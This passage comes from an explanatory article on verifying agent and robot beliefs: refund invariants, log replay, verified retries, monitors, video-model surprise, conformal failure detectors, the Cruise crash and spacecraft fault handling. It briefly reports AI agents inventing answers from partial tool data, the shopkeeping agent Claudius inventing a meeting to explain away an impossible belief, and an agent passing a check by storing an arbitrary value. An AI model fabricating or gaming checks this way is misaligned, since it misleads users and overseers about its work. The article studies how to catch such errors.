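The program counts in cents because computers can introduce small rounding errors when they add decimal fractions.

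The failed check shows that the records break the rule by €30, but not why. The bank may have declined one of the refunds, or the second may have been meant to replace the first. Someone may have filed a refund under the wrong order, or the customer may have paid for another item later. Every record may also be true, which would mean the shop has refunded too much. Unlike an altitude below the ground, a broken business rule is possible unless the payment system enforces the rule.

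It is better to run the check before each refund. Once the shop has refunded €60, the most it can still refund is

80 − 60 = €20

so the software should refuse to send €50. The calculation has to include refunds that are still in progress. If two agents handle the same order, both may read the records before either has paid, see no refunds and approve their own. The payment system therefore has to check the total and record the new refund in one indivisible step.

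A logic solver can handle larger sets of rules. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, translated agents' written beliefs into logical statements and gave them to a solver called Clingo. In Clingo's language, the refund example looks like this:

```
paid(80).  refund(1,60).  refund(2,50).
:- paid(P), #sum{X,I : refund(I,X)} > P.
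```

The second line forbids any state in which total refunds exceed the payment, so Clingo finds that no consistent state exists. Kostka and Chudziak's system then looks for the smallest group of conflicting statements, which is similar to a conflict set in Reiter's method of diagnosis. It explains the conflict in ordinary language and gives the agent up to three attempts to correct its beliefs.

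The researchers tested the system on agents that delivered supplies to the districts of a simulated city. GPT-4o did well with or without written beliefs and the solver, while the results of some other models varied widely. Because the researchers switched both components on together, the experiment does not show how much the solver contributed. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Vague language limited the system because the solver, Clingo, checks only the translation. If the translation leaves out the €50 refund, Clingo will correctly find the remaining statements consistent. A developer can reduce this risk by copying amounts and dates directly from a database and translating only what exists as prose.

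A check can also be precise but too weak. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent that writes conditions for code to test, such as whether the final answer "is known". One task is to work out how long it would take the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge to run to the Moon. The agent meets the condition for his speed by storing any value, even 2,000 km/h. The code also needs a range check to reject impossible values.

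### Replaying the log

An online shop has a reliable record of what each customer has done, because its software logs every event. Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues (2026), in *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce*, use this log to check what a shopping assistant says about a customer. Their program starts with an empty basket and replays the events in order:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here xₜ is the customer's state after event eₜ, and f is a fixed set of rules. For example, adding a shirt puts it in the basket, and a purchase marks the order as complete. The assistant states its beliefs in named fields, and the program checks them against four invariants. The assistant must be right about whether the basket is empty, whether checkout has started and whether the order is complete, and it must not list items or quantities that aren't in the basket.

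The researchers tested four models on 90 real shopping sessions, checking their claims about whether the basket was empty and whether checkout had started. Without the replayed state, 86% to 97% of the models' claims were correct. When encouraged to answer "unknown" if unsure, the models declined at least 73% of the questions. When the researchers put the replayed state in the prompt, accuracy rose to between 99.5% and 100%, and the models answered 84% to 99% of the questions. The models then mostly just had to copy the state, so this is an easy way to prevent errors, and the invariants can catch the few that remain.

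Each invariant compares one kind of claim with the log, so none of them tests whether the claims make sense together. In one test scenario, the verified reply told the customer that checkout had not started but the order was complete. Unless "checkout" meant a new purchase, that is impossible. Another invariant would cover it:

if the order is complete, checkout has started

Carvalho and colleagues also showed sample replies to 42 people. In one scenario, the reply included a false claim about checkout in an otherwise accurate summary. Of the people who saw this reply, 71% judged it correct, compared with only 29% of those who saw the corrected version. A shop therefore can't rely on its customers to notice such mistakes.

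### Checking that an action took effect

An agent's beliefs about its own actions can be wrong too. Suppose it sends the remaining €20 refund and the call times out. The payment may have gone through and only the reply been lost. Trying again would then pay the customer twice. The invariant would catch this on the €80 order, because 60 + 20 + 20 is more than 80, but not on a €200 order.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a check before retrying an action that timed out. A program reads the state of the outside system and returns "true" if the action took effect, "false" if it did not, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which. The software repeats the action only if the result is "false".

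The program has to test the full result. For a refund, it should look for exactly one payment with the right request number, amount and status. A check that only looks for a refund record could pass even if the payment had failed.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, agents without the check simply retried, and they repeated an action in 72% of the account runs and 76% of the invoice runs. With the check, both figures fell to 20%. Such a check can miss some repeats, for example when a slightly outdated database copy makes a completed action look as if it never happened.

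The account task required exactly one welcome message. The checked agents repeated an action in a fifth of their runs and still scored 100%, probably because the paper's formal definition of success covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

A request number helps prevent duplicate payments, because many payment systems ignore a second request with the same number. Mansoor and colleagues build the number partly from the time of the request. The software has to store the number and reuse it, because a number recalculated for a retry could differ, and the payment system would then accept the retry as a new payment.

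An agent can also have false beliefs about how its environment works. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts the result of each action before taking it and compares the prediction with what happens. A mismatch can suggest a new rule, such as that a compound breaks down when it gets too hot. The agent cannot act on the rule until observations other than that mismatch support it. Successes the agent achieves by following the rule do not count as new support.

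With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent succeeded on 66.4% of household tasks, compared with 42.5% for a version that could not use learned rules. Requiring separate evidence would also have helped with Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, which explained away an impossible belief by inventing a meeting.

### Catching answers built on partial data

All these checks can fail if the agent's data are incomplete. In that case, the agent usually accepts the damaged data the first time it sees them, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion."

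To test whether the content of the data led agents to invent answers, the researchers kept the same tasks and the same faulty call and changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. In the main experiment, when a call kept failing with a visible error, agents that repeated it at most once invented an answer in 20.7% of runs. Agents that repeated it three or more times did so in 7.0%, and usually reported the failure. This does not prove that retrying helps, because the agents that kept retrying had already noticed that something was wrong.

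Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the agents it supervised. After an error appeared, the monitor could advise the agent during the task. It also put the final answer through a four-stage check, with code doing most of the work:

1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
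2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before the first stage can object, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. For the remaining answers, the language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was asked.

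An objection goes back to the agent, which can revise its answer once, so a mistaken objection does less harm than blocking the answer outright. The table shows the results for four agents over 2,100 trials with faults.

| Outcome | No monitor | Code stages only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Invented answer | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest report of failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

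Both the final check and the monitor's advice during the task contributed to the improvement. The advice was the main source of extra computation, adding about six model calls for every 11 steps the agent took. The benefits were uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The recalculation stage rejected some correct answers because it misread tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total.

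An earlier version had no code stages and only asked the language model whether an answer was fabricated. It raised 118 objections, including 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The model could not verify the answers because it had no way to look up the right ones.

The full monitor helped least with partial data, where invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code stages alone, they did not fall (40.7%). The monitor runs only after an error, and missing rows don't cause one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 trials with partial data. Recalculating would not have helped, because the half of the sales table that the agent received does add up to $32,000.

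The refund check has the same weakness. If the tool returns only the €60 refund, the recorded total is €60 and the invariant holds. The software will then approve another €20, although the shop has already paid back €110. To prevent this, the agent needs a figure calculated independently from the complete records, such as the payment provider's count of refunds. If the provider counts two and the agent has one, the agent's data are incomplete. The count should come from a different query or service, since the same fault could otherwise leave both results incomplete.

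### Why rereading is weak evidence

The easiest check is to ask the agent to reread its own reasoning and correct any mistakes. But the second reading uses the same model and the same evidence, so the agent still lacks any row that was missing the first time. Kaynar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and others, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that self-correction without outside evidence often makes answers worse.

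A short calculation shows how that can happen:

change in accuracy = (1 − q) · c · g − q · v · l

Here q is the share of answers that are right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the review flags, and v is the share of right answers that it flags. When the agent revises a flagged answer, g is the chance that a wrong one becomes right and l is the chance that a right one becomes wrong. Suppose 80% of the answers are right at first, the review flags 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and g and l are both one half. Revision then corrects 3% of all answers and spoils 4%, so accuracy falls to 79%. If a code check catches as many errors but flags only 1% of right answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 82.6%.

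Taking the most common of several answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, attribute this to hidden assumptions that separate attempts often share. Their system is designed to produce different lines of reasoning. It then checks each step for specific faults, such as a missing assumption or a circular argument, and repairs only the faulty steps.

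On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 43.7% exactly right with this system, 40.8% when it revised its answers freely, and 38.3% when it only reasoned step by step. Free revision helped here, contrary to what Huang's result would suggest, and a structured review helped more. A debate between several copies of the model did almost as well, at 43.1%. These were small models from 2024 answering questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent with faulty tools.

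The validator in Progression of States improved results even though it is the same model as the agent, probably because it compares the agent's beliefs with observations from the environment rather than with text the agent wrote. This suggests that a developer without a second model should at least give the reviewer the original tool outputs.

Letting an agent reason before it acts is not a reliable check either, since Kraishan's results and those of Kaynar and colleagues point in opposite directions. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, invented answers on partial data rose from 38% to 52%, and the agents became less likely to admit failure. The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without.

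Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment also suggests that reasoning helps an agent act on its beliefs more than it helps the agent check them. After the model reasoned, its actions matched its beliefs better, but the probe identified its exact position only 13% of the time, down from 35%. The model may have lost track of its position, or the information may have become harder for the probe to read. Developers have good reason to let an agent reason before it acts, but they should not treat that reasoning as a check on its beliefs.

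### Beliefs that resist formal checks

Some beliefs cannot be checked against a record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the same words can express different hidden intentions. For example, a player in the party game Werewolf may truthfully expose a partner to win the other players' trust, and every statement that player makes would pass a fact check. The paper is a proposal and does not test a way to tell these intentions apart.

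An honest customer's intentions can be just as hard to determine. Suppose someone with two shirts on order writes, "Forget the second one, it's too small." The customer may want a refund, a larger shirt or just a cancelled delivery. Code can confirm that the order contains a second shirt, that the shop has shipped it and that a refund would not exceed the payment. All three beliefs about what the customer wants can pass these checks.

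The agent can ask, "Would you like a refund of €40 or a larger size?" The customer's answer is evidence the agent did not write, and the software can store it with the order. Code can then check that the agent does what the customer chose, though not that the customer understood the question. Asking about every detail would be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only when the possible meanings of a request lead to different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo.

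## Checks for learned perception, robots and vehicles

A robot has to work out from pixels what is in front of its camera, usually with a trained neural network. It has no log of the scene to check its beliefs against, whereas an online shop can check an agent's beliefs against its log of events. The robot can still test its beliefs by predicting the next camera image and comparing the prediction with the actual image.

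### Prediction error as a residual

V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, makes this comparison in a compressed form. An encoder turns video frames into a set of numbers, called a representation, which leaves out much of the fine detail. A predictor takes the representation of past frames and estimates the representation of the frames that follow. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the prediction error as

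S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

Here x is the video, f_C(x) represents the past frames and f_T(x) the frames that followed. The predictor is p, a is the robot's action if the model uses one, and d measures the distance between prediction and observation. Researchers often call S the model's surprise. As with a classical residual, software can raise an alarm when S exceeds a limit.

But a Kalman filter also calculates how large each residual should be, and V-JEPA has no equivalent. Suppose S averages 0.2 on an empty road and 0.6 at a busy crossing, and a car that vanishes adds 0.1. A limit of 0.65 catches the vanishing car at the crossing but misses it on the empty road. A limit of 0.25 catches both but also raises an alarm at every busy crossing. A network can learn to estimate its own error, but it learns this from the same kind of data, so the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

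The encoder can also hide a mistake because it processes both the past frames and the new ones. If it fails to represent a grey cable on a grey floor, the cable is missing from both the prediction and the observation, so S stays low.

### Tests with impossible videos

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Researchers test video models in a similar way, with pairs of videos that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out in one video but never reappears in the other. The model passes a pair if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

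In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It matched or outperformed people on every property in that test. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other test sets. The researchers gave each model the length of past video that suited it best, so a robot with fixed settings might do worse.

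A few months later, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,416 realistic videos in which objects go out of sight, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a path is either clear or blocked by bricks, and a ball either rolls straight on or changes direction. Rolling straight on is possible on the clear path but impossible through the bricks, so a model cannot pass the test by judging the motion alone.

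Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. The best of the eight models, V-JEPA 2, scored only 57.5%, even though Bordes and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, scored 55.6%. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher.

The representation may contain more information about physics than the prediction error shows, so researchers train probes to label videos as possible or impossible from the representation alone. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for all the models it tested. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 reached 78% with a probe that could compare different moments of the video, but only 41% with a linear probe. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, which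 suggests a test set of about 51 items and a margin of error of about 11 points. Probes also need labelled examples of impossible events, so they may miss kinds that are missing from those examples.

### Why prediction error makes a poor alarm

A robot has to judge the video it is recording without the possible video that a test pair includes for comparison, so it needs a limit that works across many scenes.

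Hristov and colleagues tested such a limit with 256 simulated arrangements of a ball falling towards a platform. The platform was either solid or had an opening under the ball, and the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on a solid platform but impossible over an opening. On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether the platform was solid or had an opening.

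The researchers set a limit using 24 other arrangements. It flagged about 69% of the normal clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on a solid platform. Its average accuracy of 53.9% implies that it flagged about 77% of the impossible clips. The odds that a clip is impossible therefore rise after an alarm by a factor of only

0.77 / 0.69 ≈ 1.1

In a separate test on videos of interacting objects, freezing a single frame usually raised the prediction error, even though a still picture is very easy to predict.

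Errors elsewhere in the picture can also distort the score. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over the whole picture with the error at the place where the impossible event became visible, using an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by small children. The two methods gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs. On 19 of those, the whole-picture error gave the right verdict even though the error at the event gave the wrong one. Neither method beat guessing for this version, at 44% and 47%. By the end of training, the two verdicts agreed on about 89% of pairs.

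Learned perception is particularly weak at keeping track of hidden objects. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball and tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. For one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. Yet this version scored 84.2% on the original IntPhys benchmark. Extra training on balls inside containers raised that score to 93.3%, but so did training without containers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects. In videos of tricks where an object leaves a closed hand, the model's error followed the amount of movement and never the moment that people found surprising.

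Prediction error works better in small simulated worlds where the model also receives the robot's commands. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports higher errors when an object jumps to a random place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared such jumps with harmless colour changes. In a simulation of two rooms, LeWorldModel's error was only 1.3 times as large for a jump as for a colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for Fork-JEPA, a model trained to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point. On two other tasks, the models' ratios were much closer (3.4 against 2.5, and 3.0 against 1.9).

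### Setting a limit from successful runs

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Failure detectors for these robots continuously calculate a score, for example from a prediction error or from activity inside the model. Most recent detectors set the limit on this score using conformal prediction, which requires neither a covariance nor an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

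The simplest version starts with n successful runs and takes the highest score from each. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, calculates

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and sets the limit at the k-th smallest of the n scores. Now the robot makes another successful run. If the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that it exceeds the limit is therefore at most α.

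*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and an α of 0.05. That makes k equal to 19, so the limit is the highest score among those runs. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if it scores highest of all 20, which has a probability of 1 in 20. With only 18 runs, k would still be 19, but there would be no 19th score to use as the limit.

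The rounding matters when there are few runs. Suppose a designer with ten runs wants a 10% false-alarm rate and uses the ninth-smallest score as the threshold. A new run exceeds the threshold if its score ranks tenth or eleventh among the eleven, so the real rate is 2/11, or about 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, omits this correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

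Even with the correction, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs a designer might have collected. With 19 independent runs, there is a 14% chance that the resulting limit has a false-alarm rate above 10%. The method also does not guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch. A detector that scored runs at random would have a 5% false-alarm rate and detect 5% of failures.

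A robot's score may rise naturally at certain moments, such as when it grips a cup. A constant limit has to be above that peak, so it may miss a failure when the score is normally lower. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore use a limit that changes over time, calculated from the scores of successful runs. This works best if the runs keep a similar pace, because if a robot reaches the cup two seconds late, its score will peak when the limit is low again.

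The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails if the robot moves to a darker kitchen or its owner updates the model. HAKUTO-R's altitude limit failed similarly because it suited the original landing site but not the new one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes the stricter assumption that the successful runs are independent and come from the same distribution. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by training and calibrating them under deliberately altered conditions. That should help with changes similar to those the designers tried, but they can't try every change a robot might encounter.

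### Comparing failure detectors

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone:

accuracy = ½ (TPR + TNR)

TPR is the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. A detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero, so its accuracy is 50%, although it is the fastest detector possible. Detection time is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

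Papers also count detections differently. This measure counts any alarm during a failed run as a detection. The surgical robot tests count only alarms raised at or after the time the failure began, so the same detector could get a lower detection rate in those tests.

Such rates are uncertain because they come from few test runs. The surgical tests used 20 successful runs per task, and 10 failed runs for each kind of failure on the real robot. A detector with no false alarms in 20 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. If a detector caught all 10 failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%.

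Combining detectors catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines one signal that reliably detects many failures, including dangerous behaviour, with another that can give an earlier warning because it does not depend on the robot moving erratically. It raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its limit. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%, so a designer who wants 5% overall can allow each signal 2.5%.

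### Hand-written checks on tracked objects

A perception system can also list the objects around it, which lets engineers write ordinary reasonableness checks. In a driverless car, networks detect and label objects, and a tracker links detections from successive frames into paths.

Suppose a tracked car moves 20 metres between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart. That is 720 km/h, which is impossible on a road. If the software allows 250 km/h and an error of 1 metre in each position, the largest acceptable jump is about 9 metres. The car and whatever the tracker found 20 metres away are probably both real. The tracker may have mistaken one vehicle for another, so deleting the object would be dangerous. It is safer to treat both places as occupied until the tracking error is resolved.

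A car can't turn into a bicycle, but a network may reasonably change a label from "van" to "lorry" as the vehicle gets closer, so the check needs a list of impossible label changes. When the network makes one of these changes, the check doesn't show which label is right, so the software should plan for the one that needs more caution.

Objects can't vanish either. If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 m/s and the tracker lost her two seconds ago, she is within 6 metres of where it last placed her. The software should treat that area as possibly occupied, except for any parts that sensor data shows are empty. If a sensor's view is blocked, its failure to detect anyone isn't evidence that the area is empty. A list of tracked objects in ordinary code keeps a hidden object's entry until a rule removes it, unlike V-JEPA 2's predictor.

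Comparing a camera with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can expose other errors. An object's real height is

height = (height in pixels × distance) / focal length in pixels

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person who appears 170 pixels tall at 10 metres is 1.7 metres tall. If the lidar measures the distance as 40 metres instead, the person would be 6.8 metres tall. The camera image might show a person in an advertisement on a building, or the software may have matched a real person with the wrong laser echo.

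Software can check a map in the same way. If the map shows another lane to the right of the car and the cameras show a row of posts there, at least one of them is wrong. But sensors can share a weakness, for example if the car's bodywork blocks both the camera and the lidar.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise (2024) published a technical review of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent.

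The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. A human driver in the next lane hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The car had been tracking her for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent after the first collision, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her. It still detected that something occupied the space ahead and started to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact. It was travelling at 30 km/h when it hit her.

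The collision software used the tracker's latest information to decide where the impact had been. The lidar sensors supplying it detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, rather than make an emergency stop as it would after a frontal one. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the spot. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later, dragging the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

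Several signals contradicted the belief that the car had hit something at its side and could safely move.

| Time from impact | Signal |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car brakes for occupied space in front of it |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the woman and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 0 to 8.8 s | The left camera shows her feet and lower legs |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
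| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others |

Only the wheel check stopped the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. The check tested generally whether the car could still move properly, and did not identify a trapped person. It worked because the wheel sensors did not depend on the tracker. Without the check, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

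Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for such faults would have found nothing. Checking labels after the impact would not have helped either, because the collision software treats any object that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, and the error that mattered was in her position.

Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. A rule that people can't vanish would have addressed this directly. The software had tracked a woman a few metres away until another vehicle hit her, then lost her, and then the car had struck something. The software had no good reason to believe that the road under and around the car was clear until it had established where she was. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within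 five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said a software fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

### Checking a Mars route before the drive

The Cruise car moved off almost at once, but a Mars rover's operators have time to check a plan before they send it. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

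Claude received orbital images and ground-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set waypoints for the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Claude also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through the rover simulation they use every day. It checked more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions, find hazards along the route and confirm that the commands would work with the rover's flight software. This is a much stronger check than Claude's review of its own plan, because the simulation calculates what the rover would do.

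The engineers also had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly. They divided the route more finely there and made only minor changes elsewhere. Sand can be a serious hazard for rovers. Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never moved again.

Perseverance could also use its own navigation system to steer around obstacles between waypoints. Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often Claude's routes would be unsafe without these checks. But they show that a language model can plan a route for a Mars rover when engineers test the plan in simulation and compare it with pictures the model did not use.

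## Responding safely once a check has failed

After a check fails, a system often has to act before anyone knows which belief is wrong. How long it can wait depends on the time between a fault and irreversible damage, which NASA calls the time to criticality.

### Six ways to respond

The table lists a spacecraft's main options, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
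|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reading and log it | One stray value among good ones | Nobody reads the log |
| Retry | A brief glitch, if repeating does no harm | A lasting fault gives the same result |
| Switch to another source | The faulty source is known | The spare has the same fault, as on Ariane 5 |
| Rebuild the estimate from a backup | The estimate is wrong but the sensors work | The backup already contains the error |
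| Continue in a degraded mode | Stopping is impossible or too costly | The remaining functions rely on the false belief |
| Enter safe mode | There is time to wait for help | Safe mode has a fault of its own, as on Hitomi |

Most odd readings are noise, so ignoring them is usually right, but people can get used to seeing them in the log. NASA's draft handbook warns of the "normalization of deviance", in which engineers gradually accept an anomaly as normal, as happened before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The software therefore needs a limit, such as ten rejected readings in a row, after which it has to try something else.

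Rereading a sensor does no harm, but repeating an engine burn might. NASA advises that an automatic response to a failed burn must not cause a permanent loss when there was still time to fix the fault. To switch to another source, an agent often needs to know only which unit is faulty, not what has gone wrong inside it.

NASA's *HR-37*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, calls for both isolating faults and recovering from them, but allows for cases where recovery is impossible. In those cases, isolation, which here includes containing the fault, must be enough to prevent a catastrophe. For example, closing a valve can save the remaining fuel after a leak, even though the leaked fuel is lost. Software can similarly contain a false belief by ensuring that no command uses it.

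### Restoring an estimate from a backup

If the estimate is wrong but the sensors work, the software can restart from a saved estimate. This can come from the backup ephemeris that Carpenter and D'Souza recommend, which predicts the spacecraft's future positions without using new measurements. In safe mode, with the filter off, the spacecraft can also use the backup to point its antenna. One backup format that NASA has used in Earth orbit is accurate only to tens of kilometres, which was enough for those missions.

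The backup's predictions drift, so on a long mission the software has to refresh the backup from the filter. If the filter is already wrong, refreshing copies the error into the backup. One method in the NASA guide averages the filter's estimates over each orbit and predicts the present position from the orbit before last. An error that began within the last full orbit therefore cannot affect the backup. In a low Earth orbit, that leaves about an hour and a half to notice the problem.

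Software can also save the filter's full state at regular intervals and restart from the last copy made before the fault. The number of copies it has to keep is

n = ⌈D / T⌉ + 1

where D is the longest time a fault can go unnoticed, T is the time between copies, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the software saves a copy every 10 minutes and a fault can go unnoticed for 25, it needs four. It then has to calculate forward from the old copy to the present, which adds error. If the saved speed is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the position will be off by another 180 metres after half an hour.

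A full restart is not always necessary. Carpenter and D'Souza suggest an option to keep the position and speed estimates and reset only the sensor bias estimates. Hitomi's original error was in a bias estimate, so resetting it in the first few minutes might have saved the satellite.

### Safe mode, and why a landing has none

In safe mode, a spacecraft abandons its current task, switches off what it does not need, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. NASA recommends safe mode as the default response in free flight to any failure that has no specific response prepared. The spacecraft must still accept commands and send data so that operators can help it. Safe mode suits free flight because most faults there take a long time to do damage, and because a spacecraft needs very little information to survive. It can find the Sun with a simple sensor, without an estimate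 of its position.

A lander cannot wait, because gravity keeps pulling it down. According to NASA, a fault during entry, descent and landing can become critical within milliseconds to seconds, while a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to reach Earth. The lander therefore needs parts that are very unlikely to fail, or backups that take over automatically.

Other phases allow a partial retreat. A spacecraft about to dock can back off to a safe distance and try again later. A rover can stop driving, which is its version of safe mode. A crew capsule can escape from a failing rocket. But a capsule that has begun to re-enter the atmosphere has to continue, although it may be able to stop steering and fall along a simpler path.

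When an agent can't retreat, its best option is often to continue without the beliefs that failed the check. The Schiaparelli board wanted fallback landing modes, and Tolker-Nielsen suggests that these use the radar to replace the faulty estimate of the module's orientation, at least relative to the vertical.

The radar measured the module's speed over the ground along each of the module's own axes, so one way to do this is to use the direction of travel. If the module is falling almost straight down, that direction shows which way is down:

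cos α = vₓ / |v|

Here α is the tilt, vₓ is the speed along the module's long axis and |v| is the total speed. If vₓ is 76 m/s and the sideways speed is 20 m/s, the total is 78.6 m/s and the tilt is about 15 degrees. Wind makes this less accurate, because a module that hangs straight but drifts sideways at 10 m/s while falling at 79 m/s will appear tilted by 7 degrees. At a range of 4 km, that causes an altitude error of about 30 metres, compared with Schiaparelli's error of nearly 8 km. The gyroscope was working again by then, so it could have tracked the orientation from this new starting point during the engine burn.

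This estimate, unlike Schiaparelli's actual response, does not use the suspect orientation. Designers should list the beliefs each response depends on and rule out that response for any alarm that casts doubt on one of them.

### How SLIM landed on one engine

In January 2024, the Japanese lander SLIM lost most of the thrust from one of its two main engines about 50 metres above the Moon, but still landed. Project manager Sakai reports in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing* that total thrust suddenly fell to about 55% while the engine commands stayed almost constant. A picture taken two seconds later shows what looks like an engine nozzle falling away.

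The remaining engine could only just balance lunar gravity, so the lander kept sinking at 2 to 3 m/s. It also drifted, because the two engines no longer cancelled each other's sideways thrust. The onboard software detected the abnormality at the end of the hover and changed mode. It kept the engine firing, tilted the lander to reduce the drift, continued the landing, and released two small robots about 5 metres above the ground.

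SLIM touched down at about 1.4 m/s, 34 seconds after the engine failed. That was slower than the specified 1.8 to 2.8 m/s, but the sideways speed was too high, and the lander came to rest with its engine pointing up and its solar panels facing away from the Sun. It could now wait for help, and controllers followed a procedure they had prepared. They downloaded the landing data, turned off heaters, took pictures, and disconnected the battery with about 12% of its charge left, so that SLIM could restart once sunlight reached the panels.

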